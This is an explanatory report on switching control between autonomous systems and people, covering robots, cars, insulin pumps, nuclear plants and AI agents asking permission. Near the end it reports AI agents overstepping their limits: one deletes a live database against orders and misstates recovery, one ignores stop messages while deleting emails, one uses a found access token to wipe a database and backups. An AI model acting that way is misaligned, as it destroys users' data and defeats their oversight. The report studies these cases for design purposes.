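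A late takeover can also do harm. The driver may grab the joystick while the robot is halfway round an obstacle and steer into it. If each late takeover adds an average loss of B, the condition becomes

s(p − h)L > c + (1 − s)B

| Chance of taking over in time | Threshold for p if late takeovers are harmless | Threshold for p if they cost 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 8% | 12% |
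| 10% | 32% | 68% |

If a driver loses 100 points for a late takeover and has a 10% chance of being in time, the driver should never take over, because the threshold for doing so is above 100%.

A slower driver should take over less often, because a switch that will probably come too late isn't worth much. An earlier warning would help that driver by raising s, which depends on how much time the warning leaves and what the driver was doing.

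In that situation the robot needs another option, such as stopping. Suppose the robot has a 20% chance of failing, the driver has a 10% chance of taking over in time, and late takeovers are harmless. Carrying on has an expected loss of 200 points. Calling the driver has an expected loss of 212, because the call adds 30 points and the driver is usually too late to help. If the time lost by stopping counts as 50 points, the robot should stop.

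The threshold also depends on how bad a failure would be. If L is 100 instead of 1,000, even a driver who is certain to take over in time should wait until the robot's chance of failing exceeds 32%. A bar that turns red at the same score everywhere therefore can't suit both a robot that might get stuck and one that might fall downstairs.

### Whether the person can fix the problem

Even with a perfectly calibrated estimate of p, applying this rule requires knowing how likely a driver would be to fail after taking over. Suppose the robot is 80% likely to fail in two situations. In the first, it is stuck against a chair, and a driver who reverses it would fail only 10% of the time. In the second, its battery is nearly flat and will probably run out before it reaches the exit, whoever is driving, so the driver would also fail 80% of the time.

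The *intervention value* of a switch is the number of points it is expected to save minus the points it loses, s(p − h)L − c. If the driver is certain to be in time, the earlier numbers give 670 points for the chair and −30 for the battery. The display shows 80% in both cases, so no threshold on the displayed number can separate them. Recalibrating the display wouldn't help, because both cases would get the same new number.

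Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how much this matters for AI agents. They had small language models do household tasks in a text-based simulation. They then replayed each run to a chosen point and tried every option from there: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert program, and quitting. This let them calculate a switching rule's *regret*, which is how much worse its choices turned out, on average, than the best available option.

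A rule based on the estimated chance of failure had a regret of 0.51. Training the predictor on how well a handoff turned out, instead of on whether the agent failed, reduced regret to 0.09 with the same inputs, prediction method and way of setting thresholds. The failure-based rule did worse because a high chance of failure did not indicate whether to hand off or quit. When the failure score was above 0.7, handing off was the best option 46% of the time and quitting was best 48% of the time.

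Better calibration did not reduce regret. Zhang and colleagues recalibrated another signal, the agent's confidence, and cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but its regret stayed at 0.318.

Those comparisons used an idealised expert. In a further test on 300 new tasks, the agent handed over to GPT-5.4, a much stronger model:

| Rule | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over when failure looks likely | 48% | 37% |
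| Choose using what was learned from past handoffs | 35% | 45% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |

Handing over to GPT-5.4 about a third of the time worked better than always handing over, so the small agents presumably finished some tasks that GPT-5.4 would have failed. Success scored +1, failure −1 and quitting 0, with small penalties for steps and handoffs. The best rule scored only 0.03 more than quitting every task at the start, so the practical benefit was modest.

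The improvement was also much smaller on other kinds of task. In a simulated science laboratory, regret fell by 0.08. On two sets of reasoning questions, it fell by 0.03 or less. The only intervention there was to have the same model check its answer, and a better rule for calling in help cannot achieve much when the help is weak.

Researchers on *learning to defer* had already made the decision depend on the expert's ability. They train a model together with a rule for passing some cases to an expert, counting the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the expert's mistakes on the rest. In the simplest version, the model passes a case to the expert whenever the expert is more likely to be right. This is the switching rule with s = 1 and c = 0. Zhang and colleagues consider this the closest formal precedent for their work, and cite a 2020 paper by Mozannar and Sontag.

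Data for setting a handoff rule are easier to collect for a single decision than for a long task. A doctor can label every scan in a training set, including those the model would have handled. But an agent's task normally continues in only one way, so nobody sees what would have happened after a handoff. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to replay tasks, which roughly doubled the cost of continuing them from each chosen point. In a separate experiment, a quarter of the extra runs kept 92% of the improvement.

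Their handoffs were to software, which can restart from the same point as often as needed. Repeating a handoff that way with people would be slow and expensive. The experiment with novices in simulated tunnels came close, because the researchers knew how far the robot would have got alone.

### When the operator may not step in

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) extends the calculation to a series of decisions. It assumes that an operator who should override the machine does so only with probability s, perhaps because of tiredness or too much trust, but always takes control if the machine also asks for a handover.

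Their theorem uses matrices, but the main idea needs only a few numbers. Let D be the extra future cost of leaving the machine in control, H the operator's cost of taking over and A the machine's cost of asking. Compared with having the person already in control, the three options cost:

- D if the machine stays in control
- H + (1 − s)D if the operator tries to override it
- H + A if the machine asks and the operator accepts

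Overriding is better than leaving the machine alone when

D > H / s

which is the earlier rule with D = (p − h)L and H = c. A handover that the machine requests is better than an override when D > A / (1 − s). Asking is therefore most useful when the operator is unlikely to act unprompted.

The theorem's published conditions do not always select the lowest-cost option. For example, if H is 0.3, A is 0.2, s is 0.3 and D is 0.4, the conditions select a requested handover, which costs 0.5, although leaving the machine in control would cost 0.4. Comparing the three costs directly avoids the problem.

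Banik and Hovakimyan's second theorem gives the lowest s at which an override can ever be the best choice:

s = H / (H + A)

With the same costs, it is 0.6. They suggest alerting an operator whose record of interventions falls below this level, or making it easier to take over.

They tested their rule on a simulated drone descending to a target height, with a simulated human pilot. The rule's total cost was 40.5, 6% less than using the human pilot throughout (43.2) and 11% less than using the autopilot throughout (45.6). The paper's conclusion gives savings of 35% and 47%, which do not match its results table. A simpler rule, which called the human whenever the drone was too far from its target state, had a total cost of 55.3. It averaged 0.9 switches per run, compared with 1.8 for their rule, so its higher cost seems to have come from when it switched rather than how often.

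The simulated pilot's attentiveness followed a fixed schedule that was available to the software in advance. Deployed software would have to estimate s from an operator's past behaviour, and the estimate could be poor if the operator had rarely needed to intervene.

### Switching back and forth

A rule with one threshold can switch control every few seconds. If the threshold is 5% and a noisy estimate of p alternates between 4% and 6%, control repeatedly passes to the driver and back, and each switch is disruptive.

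Chiou and colleagues ran into this problem with software that could switch control in either direction. The software calculated how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal on a map without unexpected obstacles. It subtracted the actual speed and smoothed the result over time:

new average = 0.06 × latest shortfall + 0.94 × old average

When the average exceeded 0.07 metres per second, the software took control away from whoever was driving. The team had chosen both numbers to match the switches people made in the earlier maze experiment. In a pilot test, the software still switched too often to be practical.

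The usual remedy is to have separate thresholds for leaving and resuming autonomy, an arrangement called *hysteresis*. The costs of switching determine how far apart they should be. Suppose that, of the 30 points in the earlier example, 20 are for the work the driver cannot do while driving and 10 are for the disruption of the switch. Once the driver has taken over, another stretch of manual driving costs 20 points in expected failures and 20 in lost work. Handing back costs 10 points for the disruption, plus 1,000p in expected failures. The driver should hand back when

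1,000p + 10 < 40

or when p is below 3%. The robot should therefore lose control when its chance of failing rises above 5% and regain it only when the chance falls below 3%. In between, whoever is in control should keep it.

A gap between the thresholds also guarantees a minimum time between switches, as long as the estimate cannot jump. If the estimate changes by at most half a percentage point per second, crossing the two-point gap takes at least four seconds. This minimum time matters because a machine that is stable under either of two controllers can become unstable if it switches between them too quickly. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves a general version of the guarantee and shows that a wide enough gap keeps the system stable.

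Engineers can require the system to stay at each level of autonomy for a minimum time before switching again. This prevents rapid switching even if the reliability estimate jumps, but it can delay an urgent switch, so an emergency stop should be exempt.

Chiou and colleagues replaced their single threshold with rules that partly accounted for what the robot was doing. For example, the software did not intervene when the robot was reversing, because the researchers assumed the driver was trying to free it. They also stopped the software from switching control again for a couple of seconds after each change.

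### Who starts the switch

In *human-initiated switching*, only the operator can change the level of autonomy. In *system-initiated switching*, only the machine can, and in *mixed-initiative switching*, either can. The names vary. Contreras and colleagues, for instance, call the first "adjustable autonomy" and the second "sliding autonomy".

Roehr and Shi, in *Using a self-confidence measure for a system-initiated switch between autonomy modes*, propose a very simple rule for lunar robots. The robot works alone as long as

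confidence > 1 − trust

where confidence is its estimated chance of success and trust is based on its success rate in past runs. In their simulation, the robot could move to a higher level of autonomy only after 100 runs with at least 80% success.

Taken literally, this rule lets a robot that succeeded in 90% of past runs keep control until its estimated chance of success falls to 10%. In the earlier example, the switch should happen at 95%. Roehr and Shi's rule doesn't compare the robot with the operator or consider how bad a failure would be, so a robot with a good record could keep control when a person would do much better.

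The case for letting the machine start a switch is that operators may be too busy to notice that one is needed. Roehr and Shi cite an experiment by Baker and Yanco in which operators performed poorly when they had to change the autonomy level themselves, because working out the robot's situation distracted them from their task. Baker and Yanco's solution was software that suggested when to switch.

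Chiou and colleagues compared the arrangements in two experiments. In the first, 16 people from the earlier maze study returned to the same simulated maze. In the second, 12 people used a real robot to search offices in a university building for stuffed animals that represented disaster victims.

| Who could switch | Maze: time | Maze: switches | Maze: workload | Building: time | Building: switches | Building: workload |
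|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 419 s | 10.4 | 44 | 328 s | 9.1 | 26 |
| Software only | 392 s | 3.1 | 29 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Either | 374 s | 13.6 | 33 | 350 s | 15.1 | 30 |

In the maze, people were significantly faster and reported less workload when the software could switch. But the human-initiated results came from their first visit, seven months earlier, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement. When either side could switch, the software made an average of only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches, and for four people it made none. One participant found it reassuring that the robot would "do something meaningful" if neglected, and this reassurance may have helped people concentrate on their other task.

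In the building, the team varied the order of the arrangements, so practice was less of a problem. Mixed-initiative switching was no longer faster. It took longer on average than human-initiated switching, although the difference was not statistically significant.

In the building, the operators and the software also came into conflict. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it. The software was still comparing their progress with the route to the centre of the room, so it measured the detour as poor driving and switched to autonomy. The operators switched back to finish what they were doing. Runs in which the software switched more often also tended to take longer, either because of these conflicts or because the software intervened more when people were already struggling.

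The minimum stay of a couple of seconds did not prevent the conflict. Separate thresholds and minimum stays help against switching caused by noise, but here the operator and the software had different goals, and still did when the minimum stay ended. The software needed a signal that the operator had changed the plan.

A simple precedence rule settles whose request takes effect when the person and the software disagree. In the powered wheelchair that Miller and colleagues studied, the user's request to change level always overrides the software's. The software's request depends only on how close the nearest obstacle is and for how long. The software can still act when the person makes no request, which is useful because, as Chiou and colleagues point out, an operator may be incapacitated or may lose contact with the robot.

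*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) compared system-initiated with human-initiated switching for a robot in a simulated office. When the robot started the switches, people worked more efficiently and with less effort, but they understood the robot's situation less well. This is another drawback of system-initiated switching, because people with a poorer understanding may respond more slowly and make more mistakes when the robot hands over control, which would lower s and raise h.

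### Insulin pumps that leave automatic mode

People with type 1 diabetes have used system-initiated switching at home for years. In a *hybrid closed-loop* system, a sensor measures glucose under the skin and software adjusts the background flow of insulin from a pump. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* explains that the user still has to program doses for meals. The first commercial version, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, came out in 2016.

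The 670G stops adjusting insulin automatically when its data look doubtful or its adjustments do not seem to be working. *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart*, a trial of two types of insulin, lists several triggers. One is glucose above 300 mg/dL for an hour, or above 250 mg/dL for three hours. Another is four hours at the software's maximum rate of insulin, or two and a half hours at its minimum. Such long periods can mean that the sensor is wrong or that insulin is not reaching the body.

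After a spell at the maximum or minimum rate, the pump spends up to 90 minutes in a state called "safe basal", delivering background insulin at a fixed rate, before it hands over control. This gives the user time to respond, which raises s. Of the 1,194 exits from automatic mode in the trial, high glucose accounted for 30%, the limits on maximum and minimum delivery for 28%, and users turning the mode off for 14%. Most of the rest had no identified cause.

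Exits from automatic mode became fairly rare in later pumps. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, a trial of a newer version, participants averaged 1.2 exits a week and spent over 94% of the time in automatic mode. The most common causes were users turning it off (0.3 a week) and the safe-basal period running out, either because the user had not calibrated the sensor (0.3) or because the sensor had expired (0.2). *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* found that 4,120 users averaged 0.9 exits a week. The pump started 0.4 of these and users started 0.5.

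About a quarter of the exits in the trial happened overnight, roughly one every three weeks for each person. The pump's data may be unreliable enough to justify an exit at 3 a.m., but a sleeping user is unlikely to take over quickly.

*Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks*, which pooled several trials of a different system, describes two adults who had episodes of severe low blood sugar an hour after their systems lost the wireless link to the pump. The software had predicted low glucose and suspended insulin before the link failed. The lost link may not have caused either episode, since one person had been unusually active that day and the other had probably delivered too much insulin by mistake. But designers still have to decide what a system should do if it loses contact partway through a protective action.

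Frequent demands on users can also make them stop using a system. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* reports that up to a third of the users of a first-generation system had stopped using its algorithm within three to six months. Their reasons included frustration with the technology, harder work than they expected, supply problems and discomfort. According to the Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019), nearly a fifth of first-time 670G users in one study stopped, mainly because of the system's technical demands.

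Other users keep the pump but use automatic mode less. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children, ten of whom eventually stopped. The average share of time in automatic mode fell from 78% after four weeks to 63% after six months.

Switching out of automatic mode takes a few minutes and may also bring the user closer to abandoning that mode altogether, even when the switch looks worthwhile by itself. The decision to switch should therefore take into account the benefit the user would lose by abandoning automatic mode.

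*One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents* reports that nobody dropped out in a year, and that the children were still in automatic mode 86% of the time. The clinic had selected the children and introduced the system gradually, starting with a week of using only the sensor, but it is unclear from the study which of these steps helped. Better sensors can also prevent some exits from automatic mode. According to *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*, the 780G's older sensor needs a finger-prick calibration every 12 hours, while the newer one needs none.

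### When an AI agent should ask

Unlike a moving robot, an AI agent can often pause before acting and ask its user. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gave a rule for when to ask, using the example of a program that read emails and offered to schedule meetings. The program should go ahead if it estimated a high probability that the user wanted a meeting, do nothing if the probability was low, and ask if it was in between. The thresholds depended on the benefit of helping, the harm of a wrong guess and how much an interruption would disturb the user.

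Suppose an agent is about to remove a file, there is a 5% chance that the user wants to keep it, and we count the interruption of asking as a loss of 5 points. If permanently deleting a wanted file is a loss of 1,000 points, the expected loss from deleting is 50 points, so the agent should ask. If the agent moves the file to the Trash instead, and having to restore it is a loss of 10 points, the expected loss is only 0.5 points, so the agent should proceed without asking.

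*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether ten AI models make such distinctions. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives a user's request, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. The scenarios include 48 pairs designed to differ in one respect, such as whether the user requested the action or whether it can be undone. Three computer science students gave answers for comparison.

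The models often acted when most of the students would not have. The rate ranged from 20% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B. The models acted less often when an action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference.

The students' answers are a limited standard, since each student agreed with the other two on only 74% to 80% of scenarios. Agreement with them was also a poor measure of judgement. Pochampally wrote a rule that looked for certain words, and it agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But it changed its answer in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models responded to the change in 46% to 71% of them. An agent could therefore score well without distinguishing between deleting a file and moving it to the Trash.

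Models also asked less often when they had to do the task themselves. Pochampally gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks with simulated tools, including a way to ask the user a question. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements about these scenarios, but it asked the user something in only 4.2% of the tasks. The rate fell for all ten models. The cause is unclear because the tasks differed from the judgements in several ways, including that the model had to come up with the action itself. Still, a developer who tests an agent only by asking what it would do could expect far more questions than users will get.

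An agent that words a question badly may have to interrupt the user twice, because the first answer may not be useful. When an agent asked only for permission, the reply "Yes, go ahead with that action" led it to act 97.5% of the time. When it asked about timing, the same reply worked only 33% of the time, because "yes" did not answer the question.

The models did much better when they had written rules. Three of them scored between 97% and 100% on cases where a stated policy determined whether to act or ask, and their few mistakes were unnecessary questions. Those cases were simpler than most real work, but the result suggests that developers should not leave the whole decision to a model's judgement. A rule such as "ask before permanently deleting anything" sets the threshold in advance for the actions where a mistake would do the most harm.

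## How much time a person needs to take over

Whether an operator takes over in time depends on how long the takeover takes and on the *time budget*, the time between the first usable warning and the moment it becomes too late to prevent the harm.

### The stages of a takeover

Suppose the search robot is rolling towards a stairwell 5 metres away at half a metre per second, and its bar turns red. The driver has 10 seconds and is looking at another screen. With invented but plausible times, the takeover might go like this:

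| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The driver sees the red bar | 3 s |
| Understanding | The driver finds the stairwell in the camera picture | 3 s |
| Deciding | The driver chooses to stop the robot instead of steering round | 1 s |
| Acting | The driver picks up the joystick and pulls it back | 1 s |
| System's response | The command reaches the robot and the robot stops | 1 s |

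The total is 9 seconds, so the driver has a second to spare. A buzzer could save up to 3 seconds, but it wouldn't help the driver find the stairwell in the picture. A better joystick could save at most 1 second. A poor radio link adds its delay twice, once to the camera picture and once to the driver's command.

All of these times vary from one occasion to the next, so the chance of taking over in time is

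s = P(noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + response ≤ time budget)

An average total below the budget is therefore not enough. If the driver looks up two seconds later than usual, the robot falls.

### Five seconds or seven

Most measurements of takeovers come from driving simulators. For *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues had 32 BMW employees sit in a simulated car that drove itself at 120 km/h while they did a task on a tablet computer. The researchers told them the system was flawless and would alert them if they had to take over. Then the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal a crash blocking the lane, and their own car sounded a tone and displayed an icon. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would hit the crashed vehicles, and the other half had 7. A separate group met the same crash while driving by hand,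 without a warning sound.

| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.1 s | 3.1 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.3 s | 3.7 s |
| Acceleration after a takeover | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Acceleration when already driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Everyone who took over did so within a few seconds, but many did it badly. They braked and swerved two to three times as hard as people who were already driving. Two drivers in the 5-second group swerved onto the hard shoulder. Most of those who changed lane did not look over their shoulder first, which caused no collisions because the experimenters had left the next lane empty. The comparison with manual driving rests on just 13 people, though the differences were large.

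Drivers given two more seconds used about half of that extra time before touching the brake. They also drove more roughly than people driving by hand with only 5 seconds, so the extra time did not make up for having been disengaged from the driving.

Drivers had less time to respond than the time to the crash, because a car needs room to stop. A car at speed v that brakes at rate a must start braking v/(2a) seconds before it would have hit the obstacle at full speed. This is 2.1 seconds at 120 km/h with hard braking of 8 m/s² on a dry road. A driver relying on the brakes alone therefore had 2.9 seconds after the 5-second warning to start braking. The average driver in that group began braking with 0.8 seconds left. Drivers can start swerving later, which helps explain why they do it, but swerving is riskier when the next lane may be occupied.

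### Typical times and slow drivers

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. On average, drivers first acted 2.72 seconds after the warning or visible hazard. Averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Comparing conditions within the same experiment gives an idea of what speeds people up or slows them down:

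| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone, tablet or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual warning alone* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer experiments.

Using a handheld device delays takeover far more than using a dashboard screen, presumably because the driver has to put the device down. At 130 km/h, a car travels 48 metres in the extra 1.33 seconds. Talking on the phone seems to cause less delay. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, lists an experiment in which a phone conversation slowed younger drivers by about 0.2 seconds in light traffic, while heavy traffic slowed them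 by 0.9 seconds without any conversation. Evidence on age is inconsistent. That experiment found no significant difference between younger and older drivers, but another found that older drivers were slower.

Drivers also take over more slowly when they are given more time. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, larger time budgets added 1.35 seconds to the average takeover. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which people had no reason to hurry. Measured takeover times therefore depend partly on how fast drivers choose to act, and a driver who took over slowly may have been able to do it faster.

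The average also understates how long the slowest drivers need. Most takeover times are fairly short, but a few are much longer. In 14 experiments that reported both the mean and the median, the mean was about 12% higher. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, as reaction times often do, a mean of 2.72 seconds implies that one driver in 20 takes more than 5.4 seconds and one in 100 takes more than 7.4. A 7-second warning, which experimenters often use, would run out before roughly the slowest 1% of drivers had touched the controls. This is a rough extrapolation because it treats all the experiments as one population, and the tail would be longer for drivers holding phones. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied much more in conditions with slower averages.

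Times on real roads can be much shorter. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. But those drivers were testing the cars and their job was to watch the road, so the average is weak evidence of how quickly a commuter watching a film would take over. Attention also fades during long supervision, and a half-hour simulator session is too short to show much of this.

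### Touching the controls and driving well

A driver who has braked or turned the wheel has only started to take over. They still have to get round the obstacle and settle back into normal driving. Liang and colleagues' review therefore splits the budget in two:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

In the studies that recommended a time budget for takeover, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to first act and had 6.00 seconds left after that, so they needed more than twice as long after their first action as before it. The recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Warning drivers earlier isn't always better, because a driver who sees nothing wrong ahead may treat the warning as a false alarm.

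The same team tested the buffer in a simulator in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). Each of 57 drivers took over nine times at 100 km/h, always with 7 seconds' warning, while doing a memory task of varying difficulty. Denser traffic made the takeovers worse on all six measures, from how hard people braked to how worried they felt. The memory task had a less consistent effect. It brought drivers closer to a collision, but they did not brake or steer significantly harder.

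Safety and comfort were best when drivers had 5 to 6 seconds left after their first action. Every driver had the same 7 seconds, so these were the ones who responded within 1 to 2 seconds. They may have done better because they were quick or alert, not only because they had more time left. The result fits the recommended 6-second buffer but doesn't establish that a slow driver given 6 seconds would drive as well as a fast one.

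Drivers take longer to return to normal driving than to physically take over. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues had 20 people answer trivia questions on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself along a motorway. After physically taking over, the participants needed another 15 to 25 seconds to drive normally again. A car at 130 km/h covers 540 to 900 metres in that time. Earlier work cited in the paper put full stabilisation at up to 40 seconds.

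In a test-track study, drivers responded to an urgent alert in just over 2 seconds, but took 17 seconds on average when the car warned them in stages. The slower drivers were not necessarily in more danger, because a staged warning lets someone look at the road, check the mirrors and put down the tablet while the car is still driving. If the goal is good driving after the handover, it is a mistake to reward drivers for grabbing the wheel quickly.

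### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep to their lane on a motorway without the driver watching, which makes them Level 3. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the later 01 series allows 130 km/h and lane changes, according to *ALKS* by the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW.

The 2023 text from UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, doesn't fix a takeover time. It requires "sufficient time" for a safe transition, and sets out what the car must do while it waits:

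1. The car asks the driver to take over and goes on driving. It may slow down, but it normally may not stop.
2. Within 4 seconds, it makes the warning stronger.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, bringing itself to a stop with its hazard lights on. It has to wait at least 10 seconds after the first request before doing so.

At 130 km/h a car travels 36.1 metres per second, so it covers about 360 metres in those 10 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the normal limit for the manoeuvre, it needs another 9 seconds and 160 metres to stop. For a planned handover, such as at the end of the permitted stretch of motorway, the car must issue its request early enough to stop before that point, which at 130 km/h means at least 520 metres ahead.

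Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time and roughly matches the 8 or 9 seconds that the simulator studies suggest for a takeover plus buffer, but it is less than drivers need to return to normal driving. Drivers also aren't guaranteed the full ten seconds, because the car may begin to stop immediately after a severe failure.

The car must brake for a blocked lane by itself, at any speed it operates at, and must make an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent. The driver therefore does not have to save the car from a sudden obstacle, unlike the drivers in Gold and colleagues' experiment. This division of work is sensible because at 130 km/h, an obstacle 150 metres ahead is about 4 seconds away, and many drivers would use most of that time just to start braking.

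To keep the driver ready, the regulation also requires the car to detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 more seconds it asks them to take over. With the 10-second wait, a driver who fell asleep could travel for about 55 seconds, or 2 kilometres at full speed, before the car began to stop. The car is still driving competently during that time, and it may act sooner.

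When the car issues a takeover request, it must also switch off any entertainment on its built-in screens. This rule does not cover handheld phones, which are a distraction with a larger measured effect than the built-in screens.

A 2025 supplement to UN R157 changed the regulation's wording on engine starts and its limits on lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Countries have six months to object to the corresponding draft regulation, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

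### Half an hour in a nuclear plant

Nuclear engineers allow operators far more time. Under a common convention, the *30-minute rule*, a plant's safety case must not depend on anything the operators do in the first half-hour of an accident. The designers of the EPR, a European reactor, assumed that operators would need at least 30 minutes after the first significant signal to act from the control room, and at least an hour to act elsewhere in the plant. Britain's nuclear regulator likewise expects automatic systems to deal with faults that need a response within about 30 minutes. American practice is less uniform, and engineers can count on earlier action if they demonstrate that the crew has more time than it needs.

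Operators can press a button as quickly as a driver can brake, so they need the half-hour mostly to understand what is happening. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing water, but the instruments suggested that it had too much. The operators had plenty of alarms but misunderstood the state of the plant, and within five minutes they had mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling.

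The rule allows crews to act early but stops designers from relying on early action. Working out the problem in ten minutes adds to the margin of safety, but a crew that needs 25 minutes does not cause an accident.

### One person, several machines

An operator with several robots may be busy with one when another needs help. Researchers estimate how many one person can manage from two durations. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long the operator needs to get it going again. The estimate is

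number of machines = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a search robot can explore alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help, one driver can handle 60/15 + 1 = 5 robots. While one robot works for 60 seconds, the driver can help the four others for 15 seconds each, and then the first needs help again. If the driver needs 5 more seconds to work out what each robot is doing, interaction time rises to 20 seconds and the driver can handle only 4 robots.

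The arithmetic assumes that the robots need help one at a time. Suppose instead that all five reach a flooded corridor together, and each will be lost unless the driver finishes helping it within 30 seconds. The driver finishes with the first after 15 seconds and the second after 30. The other three are lost, even though the average neglect and interaction times are unchanged.

Queues can form even when requests don't coincide exactly. If both durations vary randomly around the same averages (exponentially, in the usual queueing model), a robot waits an average of about 19 seconds for the driver's help in a team of five and about 7 seconds in a team of three. The formula gives the number of robots that would keep the driver fully occupied, which is more than the driver can look after when delays are dangerous.

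Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) observed the effect of a shared deadline in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*. Sixteen people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze in 8 minutes. They assigned destinations, corrected routes and did a visual search whenever a robot picked up an object. Each object collected earned a point, and each robot still inside at the end lost one.

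The number of objects collected peaked at about six robots, but the number of robots lost kept rising as teams grew. The overall score was best with four to six robots. People with eight could have done as well by leaving two idle, but only three of the 16 did so. Most sent too many into the maze and then spent the last minute trying to get them all out at once. Many people will use every machine they have, so an operator may need a limit on the number.

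The same calculation applies to programmers who run several coding agents. If each agent works for 10 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of review, one person can keep three going. But neglect time is hard to predict. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use AI agents daily. One said that a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

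### AI agents that finish first

A user has unlimited time to respond to a permission prompt. When an agent acts without asking, the user has from the moment something on the screen first reveals the mistake until the damage becomes permanent.

Long runs can leave a person enough time to take over. Ten of the 12 people Pu and colleagues interviewed said they often watched an agent work so they could catch errors or wrong assumptions. One saw an agent "looking at the wrong folder" and stopped it. But people mostly found the running log of the agent's work hard to follow, and watching it felt like wasted time. One participant often missed the end of a run despite watching for it. People had trouble noticing and understanding when to take over, but they could easily stop the agent once they knew they should.

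Pu and colleagues then built a side panel that listed decisions the agent had made, and tested it with 16 people. Participants stayed with the task more and noticed gaps in their own instructions, but they also reported more mental work. A display like this could make a mistake easier to understand, but it can only help if the user has time to read about the mistake before the agent does the damage.

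Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 went wrong at different stages.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without permission. He learned of the deletion only afterwards, so he had no chance to intervene. The agent later wrote that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds", which is its own description rather than a logged time. It also said the data could not be restored, but Replit's rollback feature restored them.

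In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It started deleting them without waiting. Yue realized what was happening and sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on. To take over, she also needed time to run to the agent's computer, where she had a control that worked.

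The clearest timing comes from April 2026, when Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, reported that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent had hit a credentials problem while working in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

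Nine seconds would be a reasonable warning for a driver, who hears a loud tone and can see the road. But a PocketOS employee would have had to spot the command in a log, realise that the volume held live data and press the interrupt key. At 240 words a minute, reading 60 words of log takes 15 seconds. The employee would also have had less than nine seconds, because the deletion was a single request to another company's computers, and interrupting the agent after it had sent the request would not have cancelled it.

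The Replit case ended better because the data could still be recovered. An undo feature extends the time a person has to intervene beyond the end of the command, until the last good copy disappears, which may be days later. The user then has time to notice the loss and ask a colleague about it. Crane's agent removed that extra time by deleting the backups along with the database, although Railway later recovered the data.

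### Time available and time needed

| Situation | Time available | Time a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car at 120 km/h, crash ahead | 5 or 7 s before impact | 2 to 4 s to start braking or steering, then about 6 s more to manoeuvre comfortably |
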